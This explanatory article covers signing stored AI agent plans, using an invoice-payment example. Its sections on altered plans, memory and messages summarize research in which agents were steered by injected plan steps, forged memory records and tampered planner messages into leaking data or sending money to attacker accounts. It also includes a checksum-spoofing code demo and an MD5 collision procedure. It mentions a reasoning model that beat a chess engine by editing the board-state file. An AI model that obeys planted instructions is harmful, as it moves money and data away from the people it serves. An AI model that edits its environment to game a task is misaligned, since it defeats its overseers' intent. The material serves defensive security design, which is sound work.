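# Signing AI agent plans: why a hash is not enough and which signature schemes to use

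## What an agent plan is, and what hashes and signatures do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a program that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps state between turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or exchanging messages with other agents. A tool is any function that the software around the model can run for it, such as one that queries a database, sends an email or makes a bank transfer.

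Some agents write the whole plan before they take the first step. From then until the last step runs, the plan is ordinary data in a database, file or message queue, and anyone with write access can edit it. Signing makes such edits detectable. One component computes a short tag from the plan and a secret key, and another refuses to act on the plan unless the tag still matches it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea of a digital signature in 1976, and software publishers and payment systems rely on signatures, but using them for agent plans is newer. Whether signing helps an agent system depends less on the mathematics than on where the plan is stored, who can reach the key and what information the signer had when it signed.

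### From request to tool call

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. A clerk asks the agent to check invoice 4471 against the purchase order and, if the two agree, to pay the supplier 1,840 euros into the account ending 3021. The work then goes through these stages:

1. The planner, a language model, turns the request into a plan, which is a structured list of steps, tools and parameters.
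2. The runtime, meaning the ordinary software around the model, saves the plan in a plan store such as a database or a queue.
3. The executor loads the plan. This may happen milliseconds later, or the next morning if a manager has to approve payments first.
4. The executor works through the steps in order and calls the tool that each step names, with the parameters that the step contains.

The stored plan might look like this:

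```
[
  {"step": 1, "tool": "read_invoice",
   "args": {"invoice": "4471"}},
  {"step": 2, "tool": "compare_with_purchase_order",
   "args": {"invoice": "4471"}},
  {"step": 3, "tool": "transfer",
   "args": {"amount": "1840.00", "currency": "EUR",
            "to_account_ending": "3021"}}
]
```

An attacker wants the money to go to the account ending 7788. The attacker's plan would differ from the one the clerk asked for by only four digits in the third step.

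*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls this design plan-then-execute. The planner is usually a large model with strong reasoning. The executor can be a smaller model, or plain code that maps each step to a function call. The plan can be a numbered list in everyday language, a JSON object like the one above, or a graph that records which steps depend on which. The main alternative is ReAct (short for "reason and act"), in which the model chooses one action and looks at the result before choosing the next. A ReAct agent never has a complete plan, so only single calls can be signed in advance.

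Plans differ in how much they fix in advance. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a plan that leaves the executor no judgment calls. In *SPA* (2026), an agent design with JSON plans, a parameter can hold either a fixed value or a reference that the runtime resolves later. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why this matters for security. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls: read the calendar, then write an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank until the calendar data arrives. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can put any text in the body. The invoice plan above contains the account number as a fixed value. If it instead contained a reference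 to "the account printed on the invoice", a doctored invoice could redirect the payment without any change to the plan.

### Why a changed plan is dangerous

Security is one of the main reasons to plan first. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. A ReAct agent is exposed at every step because each tool result influences its next action. If an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted, text it reads later cannot add new ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to control-flow integrity, which keeps a conventional program on the execution paths its developers intended.

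This protection depends on the plan staying unchanged. Del Rosario and colleagues state the principle as planning in a trusted setting, then executing the immutable plan in a possibly untrusted one. But a database row is not immutable by default. Planning first moves control over the agent's actions from the web pages and emails it reads to the stored plan, so an attacker who can edit the plan gains all the control that the design denied to the author of a malicious email.

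Experiments support this, at least for models from a couple of years ago. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) inserted steps into the stored plan of a web-browsing agent running on GPT-4o. Prompt-based defences sharply reduced injections from web pages but did much less against the altered plan. Insertions that led by small, plausible steps from the user's task to the attacker's goal still succeeded in 46 percent of attempts. The agent's planner reviewed its plan as it worked and tended to reject steps unrelated to the task. An executor made of plain code does no such review, and a swapped account number would fit the clerk's task anyway. The company also cannot count on undoing the damage, because a tool call's real-world effects may be irreversible.

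All this assumes that the executor follows the plan, and many follow it only loosely. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), the plan in current implementations is text in the model's context that influences the model, but no outside mechanism enforces it. The paper found 56 execution traces (38.1 percent) in which the agent stopped before finishing its declared plan. In one, the first search failed, the agent said the compound was "diamond", and steps 2 to 6 never ran.

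*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measured how such drift affects task success. Replacing a general ReAct-style executor with executors built for each type of plan raised task success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. These figures measure task success with no attacker involved, but they are relevant to signing because a signature on a plan achieves little if the executor is a model that can depart from the plan. This is why the executor in the invoice example is plain code that makes exactly the calls in the list.

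### Digests, message authentication codes and signatures

A hash function takes a message of any length and returns a digest of fixed length. It uses no key, so everyone who runs the same function on the same plan gets the same digest, and a change of one digit in the plan produces a completely different one. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the properties that an approved function should have:

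- Preimage resistance: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find a message that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one message, nobody can feasibly find a different message with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different messages that share a digest.

For the invoice plan, second-preimage resistance stops the attacker from constructing a plan that pays 7788 and has the same digest as the clerk's plan. Collision resistance matters if the attacker can also influence the original, because they could then prepare two plans with the same digest and get the harmless one accepted first. Collisions are easier to find than preimages. For a function with 256-bit digests, NIST gives a strength of 128 bits against collisions and 256 bits against preimages, or roughly 2^128 and 2^256 operations, both far more than an attacker can perform. But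 none of these properties prevents the attacker from computing a new digest for the altered plan, so a digest stored beside the plan is weak protection against someone who can rewrite both.

A message authentication code (MAC) and a digital signature close that gap by bringing in a key.

| | What goes in | What comes out | Who can make it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | The plan | A fixed-length digest | Anyone | Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the right digest |
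| MAC | The plan and a secret key | A short tag | Holders of the secret key | Holders of the same secret key |
| Signature | The plan and a private key | A signature | The holder of the private key | Anyone who has the matching public key |

To check a MAC, the verifier computes a tag from the plan with the same key and compares it with the tag it received, so anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. To check a signature, the verifier passes the plan, the signature and the public key to a function that returns accept or reject. The public key cannot be used to make new signatures. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government standard, lists electronic funds transfer among the intended applications. It also explains that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signer produced it. Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation,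 and a shared key cannot normally provide it.

A MAC scheme has a function S that turns a key k and a plan p into a tag t = S(k, p), and a function V(k, p, t) that returns accept or reject. A signature scheme works the same way but uses two keys. The private key sk creates the tag t = S(sk, p), and the public key pk checks it with V(pk, p, t). The standard security test is the same for both. The attacker may request valid tags on as many plans of their choice as they like, and wins by producing a plan p\* they never asked about and a tag t\* that V accepts for it. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning.

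An attacker could get such examples in practice. A dishonest supplier could send the company a hundred genuine small invoices, choosing the amounts and accounts on them, and read every resulting plan and tag in the plan store. If the scheme is unforgeable, those examples don't help the supplier produce a valid tag for a new plan that pays invoice 4471 into account 7788.

Neither kind of tag hides the plan's contents, so anyone who can read the plan store can still read the amount and the account. NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* explicitly excludes confidentiality from the protections a signature gives. A company that wants to keep the plan secret has to encrypt it as well.

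### Integrity, authenticity and authorization

When someone calls a plan "verified", they may mean that nobody changed it, that a known party made it, or that the agent is allowed to carry it out. A plan can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Integrity is the claim that nobody changed the plan. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, defines it as a guarantee against unauthorized modification, with every transformation verifiable throughout the data's life. They consider it especially important now that agents may execute financial transactions. They also use the word to cover the data's accuracy. A MAC or a signature can establish only that the bytes the verifier reads are the bytes the signer tagged.

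Authenticity concerns who made the plan. A valid tag links the plan to a key, but the verifier needs separate evidence to link that key to a person or component. NIST gives the example of a signer who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature verifies even though the claim is false. The company's verifier therefore needs to know in advance which public key belongs to the service that signs its planner's output. With a MAC, the verifier can narrow the source only to the group that shares the key, because any member could have made the tag.

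Authorization is permission to act. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for every payment above 1,000 euros. Even if the plan for invoice 4471 arrives with its bytes intact and a genuine signature from the planning service, the executor should not send the 1,840 euros until the manager agrees. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this kind of pause for financial transactions. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls on agents, separates proposing an action from authorizing it. The planner is not a trusted component, and the system treats any action it proposes as data until a deterministic verifier admits it. A manager can approve the plan by signing it with their own key, but that signature releases the payment only because the company has given the verifier a rule that lets that key do so.

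A plan can pass all these checks and still be wrong. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) examines requirements that one agent passes to another in a signed list. Signing exposes any later change to the list, but not a requirement that the first agent misread before signing. Likewise, if a forged email causes the planner to write 7788 into the original plan, the signer signs that plan and the signature check passes.

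### What the verifier has to hold

To check a tag, the verifier compares what arrived with something it already has. An attacker who cannot defeat the comparison will try to supply both values. The main choice in any design is therefore what the verifier must hold that the attacker can neither rewrite nor compute.

To detect a changed plan, a verifier using a bare digest needs a copy of the correct digest stored where the attacker cannot write. A verifier using a MAC needs the secret key. The attacker may overwrite both the plan and its tag in the plan store, but cannot compute a valid tag without that key. A verifier using a signature needs no secret, only the signer's genuine public key. MACs and signatures protect the plan only if the attacker cannot use the MAC key or the private signing key, whether by stealing it or by getting the signer to tag or sign a plan of the attacker's choice.

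A public key need not be secret, NIST notes, "but its integrity must be maintained". That requirement is easy to neglect because everyone may see the key. If the company keeps the plan, the signature and the public key in one database row, and the verifier takes all three from there, an attacker who can overwrite the row can forge a plan. The attacker generates a new key pair, changes 3021 to 7788, signs the altered plan, and replaces all three values. The signature is valid under the attacker's public key, so the executor pays the attacker.

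## Working out who can change the plan

In the last example, the attacker needed only permission to write to one database row. Which protection is worth building depends on who has that permission and what else they can reach. So the company should take an inventory before it chooses an algorithm:

1. Follow one plan from the planner's output to the tool call, and write down every place where it rests or passes, including copies.
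2. For each place, list everyone and everything that can write there: users, administrators, other services, backup jobs, plugins and the agent itself.
3. For each writer, note whether they can also change the digest or tag, reach the machine that runs the check, or use the signing key.
4. List what the planner reads before it writes the plan, and who can change that material.

The inventory should record what each account can do, even if its owner isn't supposed to do it. For example, a reporting tool that logs in to the database with the runtime's password can rewrite plans.

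*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, cognition, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the outside ecosystem and governance. Checking the inventory against these layers can reveal places it has missed. According to the survey, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. A valid signature on a message therefore does not show whether the planner read a false memory beforehand.

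### Where the plan rests and passes

Suppose the invoice plan has to wait overnight for a manager's approval. The runtime saves it in a database, shows it to the manager on a web page, and puts it on a queue for the executor once the manager approves it.

The approval web page is an easily overlooked place where the plan can be changed. If the page sends the whole plan back with the manager's click, and the runtime uses that copy, a malicious browser extension on the manager's computer could display the account ending 3021 and return 7788. Patlan and colleagues list compromised extensions among the practical routes to an agent's stored context, along with poorly protected storage on the user's device and third-party cloud services. They cite a database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that was open to anyone on the internet and exposed chat contexts, API keys and internal access tokens.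 They do not report that anyone altered a plan. The runtime can keep the browser from changing the plan, without cryptography, by keeping its own copy and accepting only a plan number and a yes or no from the page.

More people and programs can write to the database than its designers usually expect. Many runtimes save a checkpoint after each step so that a job can resume after a crash or a pause. Database administrators can edit those checkpoints, and so can migration scripts, anyone able to restore a backup, and any service that shares the runtime's credentials. A checkpoint may also record which steps have finished. An attacker who resets that record could make the executor send the 1,840 euros twice without changing the plan.

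Some agent systems also let the planner and executor both update a shared memory. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems with a planner and an executor, compared this arrangement with one in which only the planner keeps a memory. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the system completed 86.2 percent of tasks with shared memory and 86.6 percent with planner-only memory. Most other pairs of models showed similarly small differences, so a company can often remove the executor's write access with little effect on task completion. The one clear exception was Gemini-2.5-pro with Gemini-2.5-flash, which fell from 79.6 percent with shared memory to 57.5 percent with planner-only memory.

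The connections to a queue are usually encrypted, but this doesn't normally prevent changes to a plan while it is in the queue. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https, detects changes to data only while it travels between the two ends of one connection. One of those ends is normally the message broker, the server that passes messages from one program to another. The broker decrypts the plan on arrival, holds it in a queue, and encrypts it again to send it to the executor. Anyone who administers the broker or breaks into it can change the plan while it is decrypted, and TLS will not detect the change.

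*Signed but Not Safe* makes the same point about mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. Mutual TLS does not cover relays, queues or logs, but a verifier can still check a signature after the message has passed through them. The paper also models a relay with no attacker, where a language model compresses each handoff to at most 120 words and can drop a requirement in the process.

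The list of writers should include the executor. If it is a language model with a tool for editing files, and the plan is a file in its working directory, it can rewrite its own instructions. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar case, in which a reasoning model beat the Stockfish chess engine by editing the file that held the board position. An agent can also spread an attacker's text. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction to a different file and did not identify it as malicious. If the runtime automatically tags everything the agent writes, such a move gives the attacker's text a valid tag. The executor should therefore have read-only access to the plan, and the check should run in a separate program that the executor cannot modify.

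### Six kinds of access

Once the inventory is complete, each entry should match one or more rows of this table.

| What happens or what the attacker can reach | What it means for the invoice plan | Protection that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption, with no attacker | A disk fault or a faulty conversion turns 3021 into 3027, or drops the comparison with the purchase order | A digest stored beside the plan. A MAC or signature also works |
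| Write access to the plan only | The attacker changes 3021 to 7788 but cannot change the digest | A digest kept where the attacker cannot write, a MAC or a signature |
| Write access to the plan and the digest | The attacker changes the account and recomputes the digest | A MAC or a signature, with the key out of the attacker's reach |
| Control of the verifier's machine | The attacker switches the check off, or replaces the public key that the verifier trusts | No tag checked on that machine. A second check elsewhere, for example in the payment service |
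| Ability to use the signing key | The attacker obtains a valid tag for a plan that pays 7788 | No tag made with that key. Limits on who can request a tag, and a separate approval under another key |
| Influence over what the planner reads | A doctored invoice leads the planner to write 7788 into the plan, and the signer then signs it | No tag on the plan. A check of the account against the company's own supplier records |

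Signing helps most against an attacker who can write to both the plan and the digest but cannot reach the key or the verifier, typically a broker administrator or an intruder with a stolen database password. A digest is enough to detect accidental corruption and is much simpler to run. If the attacker controls the verifier or can use the key, the company needs to separate machines and permissions first.

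One person often fits several rows. If the database administrator can also deploy new code to the verifier, signing the plan adds little protection against that administrator until the company splits the two roles. The inventory should group access by person or account as well as by place, since an attacker who steals an account gets all of its access.

The choice between a MAC and a signature matters when an attacker takes over a verifier. A stolen MAC key lets the attacker forge plans for every other verifier that uses the same key. If the verifier holds only a public key, the attacker can make it accept any plan but cannot forge plans for the others.

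Write access also allows attacks that leave every tag intact. An attacker can delete the invoice plan, so the supplier never gets paid. They can also replace it with last month's plan, which still has a valid tag, unless the signed data includes something that marks each plan as new.

Finally, the rows can overlap if the planner rereads its own plan, because an attacker who can write to the stored plan can then also influence what the planner reads. Some agents return the stored plan to the planner after every step so that it can revise the remaining ones. The planner may carry an attacker's change over into the revised plan, which the signer then signs. To prevent this, the runtime has to check the tag every time it loads the plan, even if only the planner will read it.

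### Experiments with altered plans

The plan injection study by Patlan and colleagues is the closest experimental match to an attacker with write access to the plan. The researchers let the attacker add text to the agent's stored context, but not change the user's request, the web pages the agent saw, its system prompt or its code.

The researchers tested two open-source web agents. Browser-use has a single controller that chooses the next step from the user's goal and the record of earlier steps. It has no separate plan, so they injected text into its memory. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into subtasks and a second component that carries them out in the browser. After each subtask, the planner checks progress against the plan and can revise it. The controller and the planner both used GPT-4o.

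The injections came in three types:

- A non-contextual injection adds the attacker's step with no link to the task. A plan for finding a recipe gains the instruction to send the user's address to an outside website.
- A task-aligned injection ties the attacker's step to the subject of the task. The recipe plan now recommends a particular app for buying the ingredients.
- A context-chained injection adds intermediate steps that lead from the task to the attacker's goal. The agent looks for restaurants that serve the dish, then looks up the user's address to find the nearest, then sends that information to the attacker's site.

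One set of tests on Agent-E used 15 tasks for each of four attacker goals and ran each task five times. Task-aligned injections changed the agent's stated opinion in 94.7 percent of runs and inserted an advertisement in 78.7 percent, but made it give a false factual answer in only 18.7 percent. Non-contextual injections never stole private data, while task-aligned ones did in 35.6 percent of runs and context-chained ones in 53.3 percent.

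A further test used 45 realistic web tasks, such as finding the most-starred climate visualisation project on GitHub. The attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both agents leaked data in more than 80 percent of attempts, whether the attack came from a web page or from the stored context. The researchers then added safety instructions to the system prompt and marked retrieved text as data. With these defences, context-chained injections succeeded in 46 percent of attempts on Agent-E, the figure mentioned earlier, and 63 percent on Browser-use. Task-aligned injections succeeded in 20.6 percent on Agent-E and 31 percent on Browser-use. Agent-E's lower figures suggest that its planner's reviews helped.

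The researchers inserted every change directly into the stored context. Their percentages therefore measure how often an agent acts on a changed plan, not how often attackers manage to change one, which each company has to work out using the inventory. The percentages also depend on persuading a language model. An executor made of plain code would ignore a sentence such as "send the user's address to example.com", because it isn't a valid step, but would carry out any edit that kept the right format.

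### Experiments with altered memory

In an earlier attack, Patlan and colleagues got a bot to send real money. The bot was built with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS bots managed more than 25 million dollars in total, according to the paper. The researchers connected their bot to an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, then replied to it with a plain request to transfer 0.001 ETH. It made the transfer, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network. Marking replies as untrusted data stopped this simple attack.

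The researchers also attacked the bot through its memory. ElizaOS kept the conversation history of all users and apps in one external database. On Discord, the researchers sent a message containing a made-up exchange in the format of ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question and stored the entire message. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the bot retrieved the false history and sent the money to the attacker's address.

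The team also wrote an instruction directly into the database of an agent that handles transfers on the Cosmos network. The instruction was to replace the recipient of all future transfers. When a user then requested a valid transfer on a test network, the money went to the attacker.

Both attacks corrupted a memory database, but they belong in different rows of the table. A MAC or signature on each record would have exposed the direct edit, provided the attacker could not use the key. It would not have exposed the message from Discord, because ElizaOS wrote that record itself and would have tagged it like any other. Neither attack required the wallet's private key. ElizaOS kept such keys away from the language model, but the model still chose the recipient, and the wallet software signed the transfer it received.

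The ElizaOS study also tested four models on a larger benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost all injections that arrived through tool results, but false memories succeeded in 55.1 percent of cases on the strongest model. Training helped more than warnings did. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of the attack reduced the attack's success rate on single-step tasks from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. Such training teaches a model to distrust suspicious instructions, but it doesn't enable the model to detect that someone has changed one account number to another.

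Tests on newer models show the same gap between text an agent has just read and text it remembers. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hid text in emails, code comments and product descriptions. The agent's memory system saved this text as a user preference, which later made a harmful request that the agent would normally refuse seem routine. The attack worked in 38.8 percent of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.3 percent on GPT-5.1 and 67.3 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. When the attacker instead tried to add a malicious task through what the agent was currently reading, Claude never complied and GPT-5.1 complied in 21.5 percent of cases.

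The attacker in these tests never wrote to the database directly. The systematic survey also cites an attack called MINJA, which got malicious records into an agent's memory with 98.2 percent success using only ordinary queries, without planting text on web pages. A company should therefore assume that anyone who can talk to an agent with a shared memory can influence what its planner reads.

Even a model that recognises the attack may leave it in place. In *Bad Memory*, Opus 4.7 spotted a planted rule that favoured a certain brand and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete. The rule therefore stayed in later sessions, when the agent would have to recognise it again.

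### Experiments with altered messages

An attacker on the network or in the broker can change the plan in transit. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker can read and alter only the messages sent to one victim agent, and knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use. The attacker uses a language model to read each intercepted message, judge how well its previous instructions worked, and write new ones for the victim.

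The researchers built teams of GPT-4o agents with two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and connected them in several ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, as a planner passes a plan to an executor. Chains were the most vulnerable overall. In 95.2 to 98.5 percent of cases on two sets of programming problems, the attacker got a chain to insert a function that scans the user's files. On biology questions, the attacker tried to change the answer to a different letter. With AutoGen, this worked in 93.1 percent of cases in a chain but only 43.9 percent when all the agents could talk to one another, probably because other agents could object.

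The same attack was tried on two existing programs for software development. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain with no step for monitoring or correction, it worked in at least 75.7 percent of cases, whichever agent the attacker chose. In ChatDev, altering messages to the agents that play the chief executive and the chief product officer never worked, but altering those to the chief technology officer or the programmer worked in 45.4 to 69.3 percent of cases. He and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase, which leave less room for stray instructions. A strict plan format similarly keeps out free text and unknown tools, but it has to accept any well-formed account number, including an attacker's.

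Dong and colleagues tested the planner-to-executor message directly. They took ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work and inserted an attack, such as setting up recurring payments to the attacker's account, at one of three points. The figures below show how often the harmful action took place.

| Where the researchers added the attack | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | Gemini-2.5-flash in both roles |
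|---|---|---|
| The planner's initial input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The message from planner to executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's reply to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |

If the planner's side signs the plan before sending it, the executor's side can detect the change in the middle row. A signature on the plan can't stop the attack in the top row, which reaches the planner before there is a plan to sign. The attack also worked best there with both groups of models. The executor's reply, in the bottom row, needs its own protection because it is a separate message that the planner reads before deciding what to do next.

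Attacks on the planner's input do more damage because they can affect the whole plan. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) states formally that an injection into one tool call changes at most one of a plan's n steps, while an injection into the planner's context can change all n. For the clerk's invoice, an attacker who reaches the planner first could not only replace the account number but also remove the comparison with the purchase order, and the signer would sign the shorter plan.

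## Testing whether a hash is enough

A digest stored beside the plan is the simplest protection discussed so far. It needs no keys, only one library call when the runtime saves the plan and another when the executor loads it. It catches accidental corruption but does not stop an attacker who can rewrite both the plan and the digest.

### Rewriting the plan and the digest together

Let p be the plan, d the digest stored beside it and H the hash function. The verifier accepts the pair (p, d) if H(p) = d. An attacker who can write to both takes three steps:

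1. Edit p to get p′, for example by changing 3021 to 7788.
2. Compute d′ = H(p′).
3. Save (p′, d′) in place of (p, d).

The verifier then computes H(p′), gets d′ and accepts. H always gives the same output for the same input, so this attacker wins the standard forgery test with certainty, after computing one hash and requesting no tags.

The attacker computes H normally and doesn't need to exploit any weakness in it, such as by finding a collision or a second preimage, so moving from SHA-256 to SHA-512 or SHA-3 doesn't help. Hashing the plan twice or mixing in a random value stored in the same database row doesn't help either, since the attacker can do the same.

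MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attack patterns, lists this attack as checksum spoofing. According to its entry, the attacker must be able to intercept and change both the message and the checksum, and must know everything needed to compute a new checksum. If computing the checksum requires a key known only to the sender and recipient, the attacker can't meet the last condition.

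Some published digests show how little the attacker needs. Polli and Pardue (2024), in *Digest Fields*, the internet standard for attaching digests to web messages, give these SHA-256 values for short pieces of JSON, written in the base64 text encoding:

| Input | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| `{"hello": "world"}` | `X48E9qOokqqrvdts8nOJRJN3OWDUoyWxBf7kbu9DBPE=` |
| `{"hello": "world"}` and a line break | `RK/0qy18MlBSVnWgjwz6lZEWjP/lF5HF9bvEF8FabDg=` |
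| `{"title": "New Title"}` and a line break | `mEkdbO7Srd9LIOegftO0aBX+VPTVz7/CSHes2Z27gc4=` |

Adding a line break changes the whole digest, so a verifier with the right digest would detect even that small change. But anyone can compute all three digests. If a row holds the "hello" text and its digest, an attacker can replace both with the "title" text and its digest, and the check will pass.

The Python program below does the same to the payment step of the invoice plan. It prints the SHA-256 digests of the step before and after the change, then runs the verifier's check twice.

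```
import hashlib

def digest(data):
    return hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()

def accepts(data, stored_digest):
    return digest(data) == stored_digest

plan = (b'{"step":3,"tool":"transfer","args":'
        b'{"amount":"1840.00","currency":"EUR",'
        b'"to_account_ending":"3021"}}')
forged = plan.replace(b"3021", b"7788")

print(digest(plan))
print(digest(forged))
print(accepts(forged, digest(plan)))    # False
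print(accepts(forged, digest(forged)))  # True
```

In the first check, the attacker has changed only the plan, and the verifier rejects it. In the second, the attacker has also replaced the digest, and the verifier accepts a payment to 7788.

A company can test this on a copy of its system. A tester logs in with each account that the inventory lists as able to write the plan, changes one digit in the plan, recomputes the digest, saves both, and checks whether the executor runs the altered plan. If it does, a digest stored there does not protect the plan from anyone who controls that account.

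Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, ran tests of this kind on saved machine-learning models. Her software writes a small file, called a manifest, beside each model and records the model's SHA-256 digest in it. Four of her eight tests used no key:

| What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The model file only | Rejected, because the digests differed |
| The digest in the manifest only | Rejected, because the digests differed |
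| The model file and the manifest together | Accepted |
| The manifest's description of the model, but not its digest | Accepted |

These are single, deliberately constructed cases, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed. Dhekne had predicted all four results from the design. The last one shows a separate limit of digests, which protect only the bytes that go into them. If the invoice plan's approval status sits in a different column from the hashed plan, an attacker can change "pending" to "approved" and the digest will still match.

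The same problem arose in February 2016, when someone broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular version of Linux, and changed download links to point to a version containing malware. The project published checksums so that users could test their downloads. The blog post *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* points out that an intruder who can edit a download link can also edit the checksum on the same site, though it does not report that this intruder did so. Linux Mint also signed its releases, but the download page didn't mention the signatures or explain how to check them.

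### Keeping the digest out of the attacker's reach

If the verifier gets the original digest d from a place where the attacker cannot write, replacing the plan p with p′ no longer works unless p′ is a second preimage, meaning a different plan with the same digest.

Suppose the planning service keeps a database of plan numbers and digests that only it can write to. The invoice plan waits overnight on the message broker. In the morning, the verifier takes the plan from the broker and fetches the digest from the planning service over TLS. A broker administrator can change the account number in the plan, but cannot change the digest that the planning service returns.

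This arrangement can still fail in several ways:

- The service computes the digest too late. If it reads the plan back from the broker to hash it, an attacker may already have edited the plan. It should hash the planner's output directly.
- The verifier accepts any digest on a list of approved ones. An attacker can then submit an old approved plan in place of the new one. The verifier should look up the digest by the number of the plan it expects.
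- The verifier treats a missing digest as permission to continue. Polli and Pardue warn that an attacker who can alter a message in transit can remove its digest altogether. A missing digest should stop the payment.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar check on the prompts and agent definitions that coding agents install. Each item in a registry has a SHA-256 digest. The installer hashes each download and stops if the result differs from that digest. This catches an altered download as long as the attacker cannot also change the digest that the installer trusts.

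If the company has a safe place for a 32-byte digest, it may have room there for the invoice plan as well, which is only a few hundred bytes long. Keeping the plan in the planning service's database and sending only the plan's number through the broker would be simpler than hashing it. A separate digest is more useful when the plan is large, or when the executor has to receive it through a system the company does not control.

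The main drawback is that every verifier needs access to the safe place whenever it checks a plan. If the planning service is down in the morning, the supplier does not get paid. If a bank or another company also has to check the plan, it needs a trustworthy connection to that service. A signature avoids both problems, because a verifier that already has the public key can check the plan without contacting anyone.

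### Second preimages and collisions

The strength of the hash function matters only if the attacker cannot replace the digest. The attacker then has to find a second preimage, which is an altered plan with the same SHA-256 digest as the original. Each altered plan has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a computer testing 10^20 plans per second would need around 4 × 10^49 years.

To find a collision, an attacker needs any two of their own plans to have the same hash. Among q different plans there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, so a million plans give about 500 billion pairs. A match becomes likely once q reaches roughly 2^128, and hashing that many plans would take the same computer about 110 billion years.

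The best published collision attacks on SHA-256 work only on a version cut down from 64 rounds of mixing to 31. Older hash functions are weaker. An ordinary computer can find a collision in MD5 within seconds, and researchers have also produced collisions in SHA-1, but nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either.

*Backdoored Linux Mint* overlooks this difference when it claims that an attacker could easily make a malicious version with the same MD5 checksum as the genuine one. The project had made the genuine version, so the attacker would have needed a second preimage, and the fast attacks on MD5 produce only collisions. The post is still right to recommend replacing MD5.

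With MD5, an attacker who can influence the original plan could exploit a collision. Suppose the company keeps MD5 digests in a safe place, and its planner copies a free-text reference from each invoice into the plan, after the account number. A dishonest supplier with an accomplice who can write to the plan store could proceed as follows:

1. The supplier predicts the plan's exact text up to the reference, and writes one version with account 3021 and another with 7788.
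2. The supplier computes a different reference for each version, chosen so that the two versions have the same MD5 digest. Cryptographers call this a chosen-prefix collision.
3. The supplier prints the reference for the 3021 version on the invoice. The planner copies it, and the company saves the digest of this harmless plan.
4. The accomplice replaces the plan with the 7788 version. The saved digest still matches.

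MD5 processes its input block by block, so if the two versions produce the same internal state at the end of a block, the same text can follow in both and their digests will still match. The references would look like random bytes, and a strict plan format might reject them. That would make the attack harder, but a hash function without known collisions is safer.

Signing the digest does not remove this danger. Most signature schemes hash the message and sign the hash, so a signature on one of two colliding plans is also valid for the other. In 2008, researchers got a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' keys, to sign a harmless-looking certificate. They had built a second certificate with a colliding MD5 hash, so they could copy the signature to it and impersonate almost any secure website.

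Polli and Pardue classify SHA-256 and SHA-512 as suitable where an attacker may be present. They forbid MD5 and SHA-1 in that situation but still allow them for detecting accidental corruption.

### Chaining the hashes

A common repair is to link the records so that changing one affects all the later ones. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(h₀ ∥ e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ e₂), and in general hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

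Here eᵢ is the i-th record, h₀ is a fixed starting value, and ∥ means that one piece of data follows another. If an attacker edits record 3 and does nothing else, the stored h₃ no longer matches.

But the attacker can recompute h₃ from h₂ and the edited record, then h₄ from the new h₃, and so on to the end. Editing record j in a chain of n records means recomputing n − j + 1 hashes. If the runtime chained the three steps of the invoice plan, an attacker who changed the account number in step 3 would recompute only one hash.

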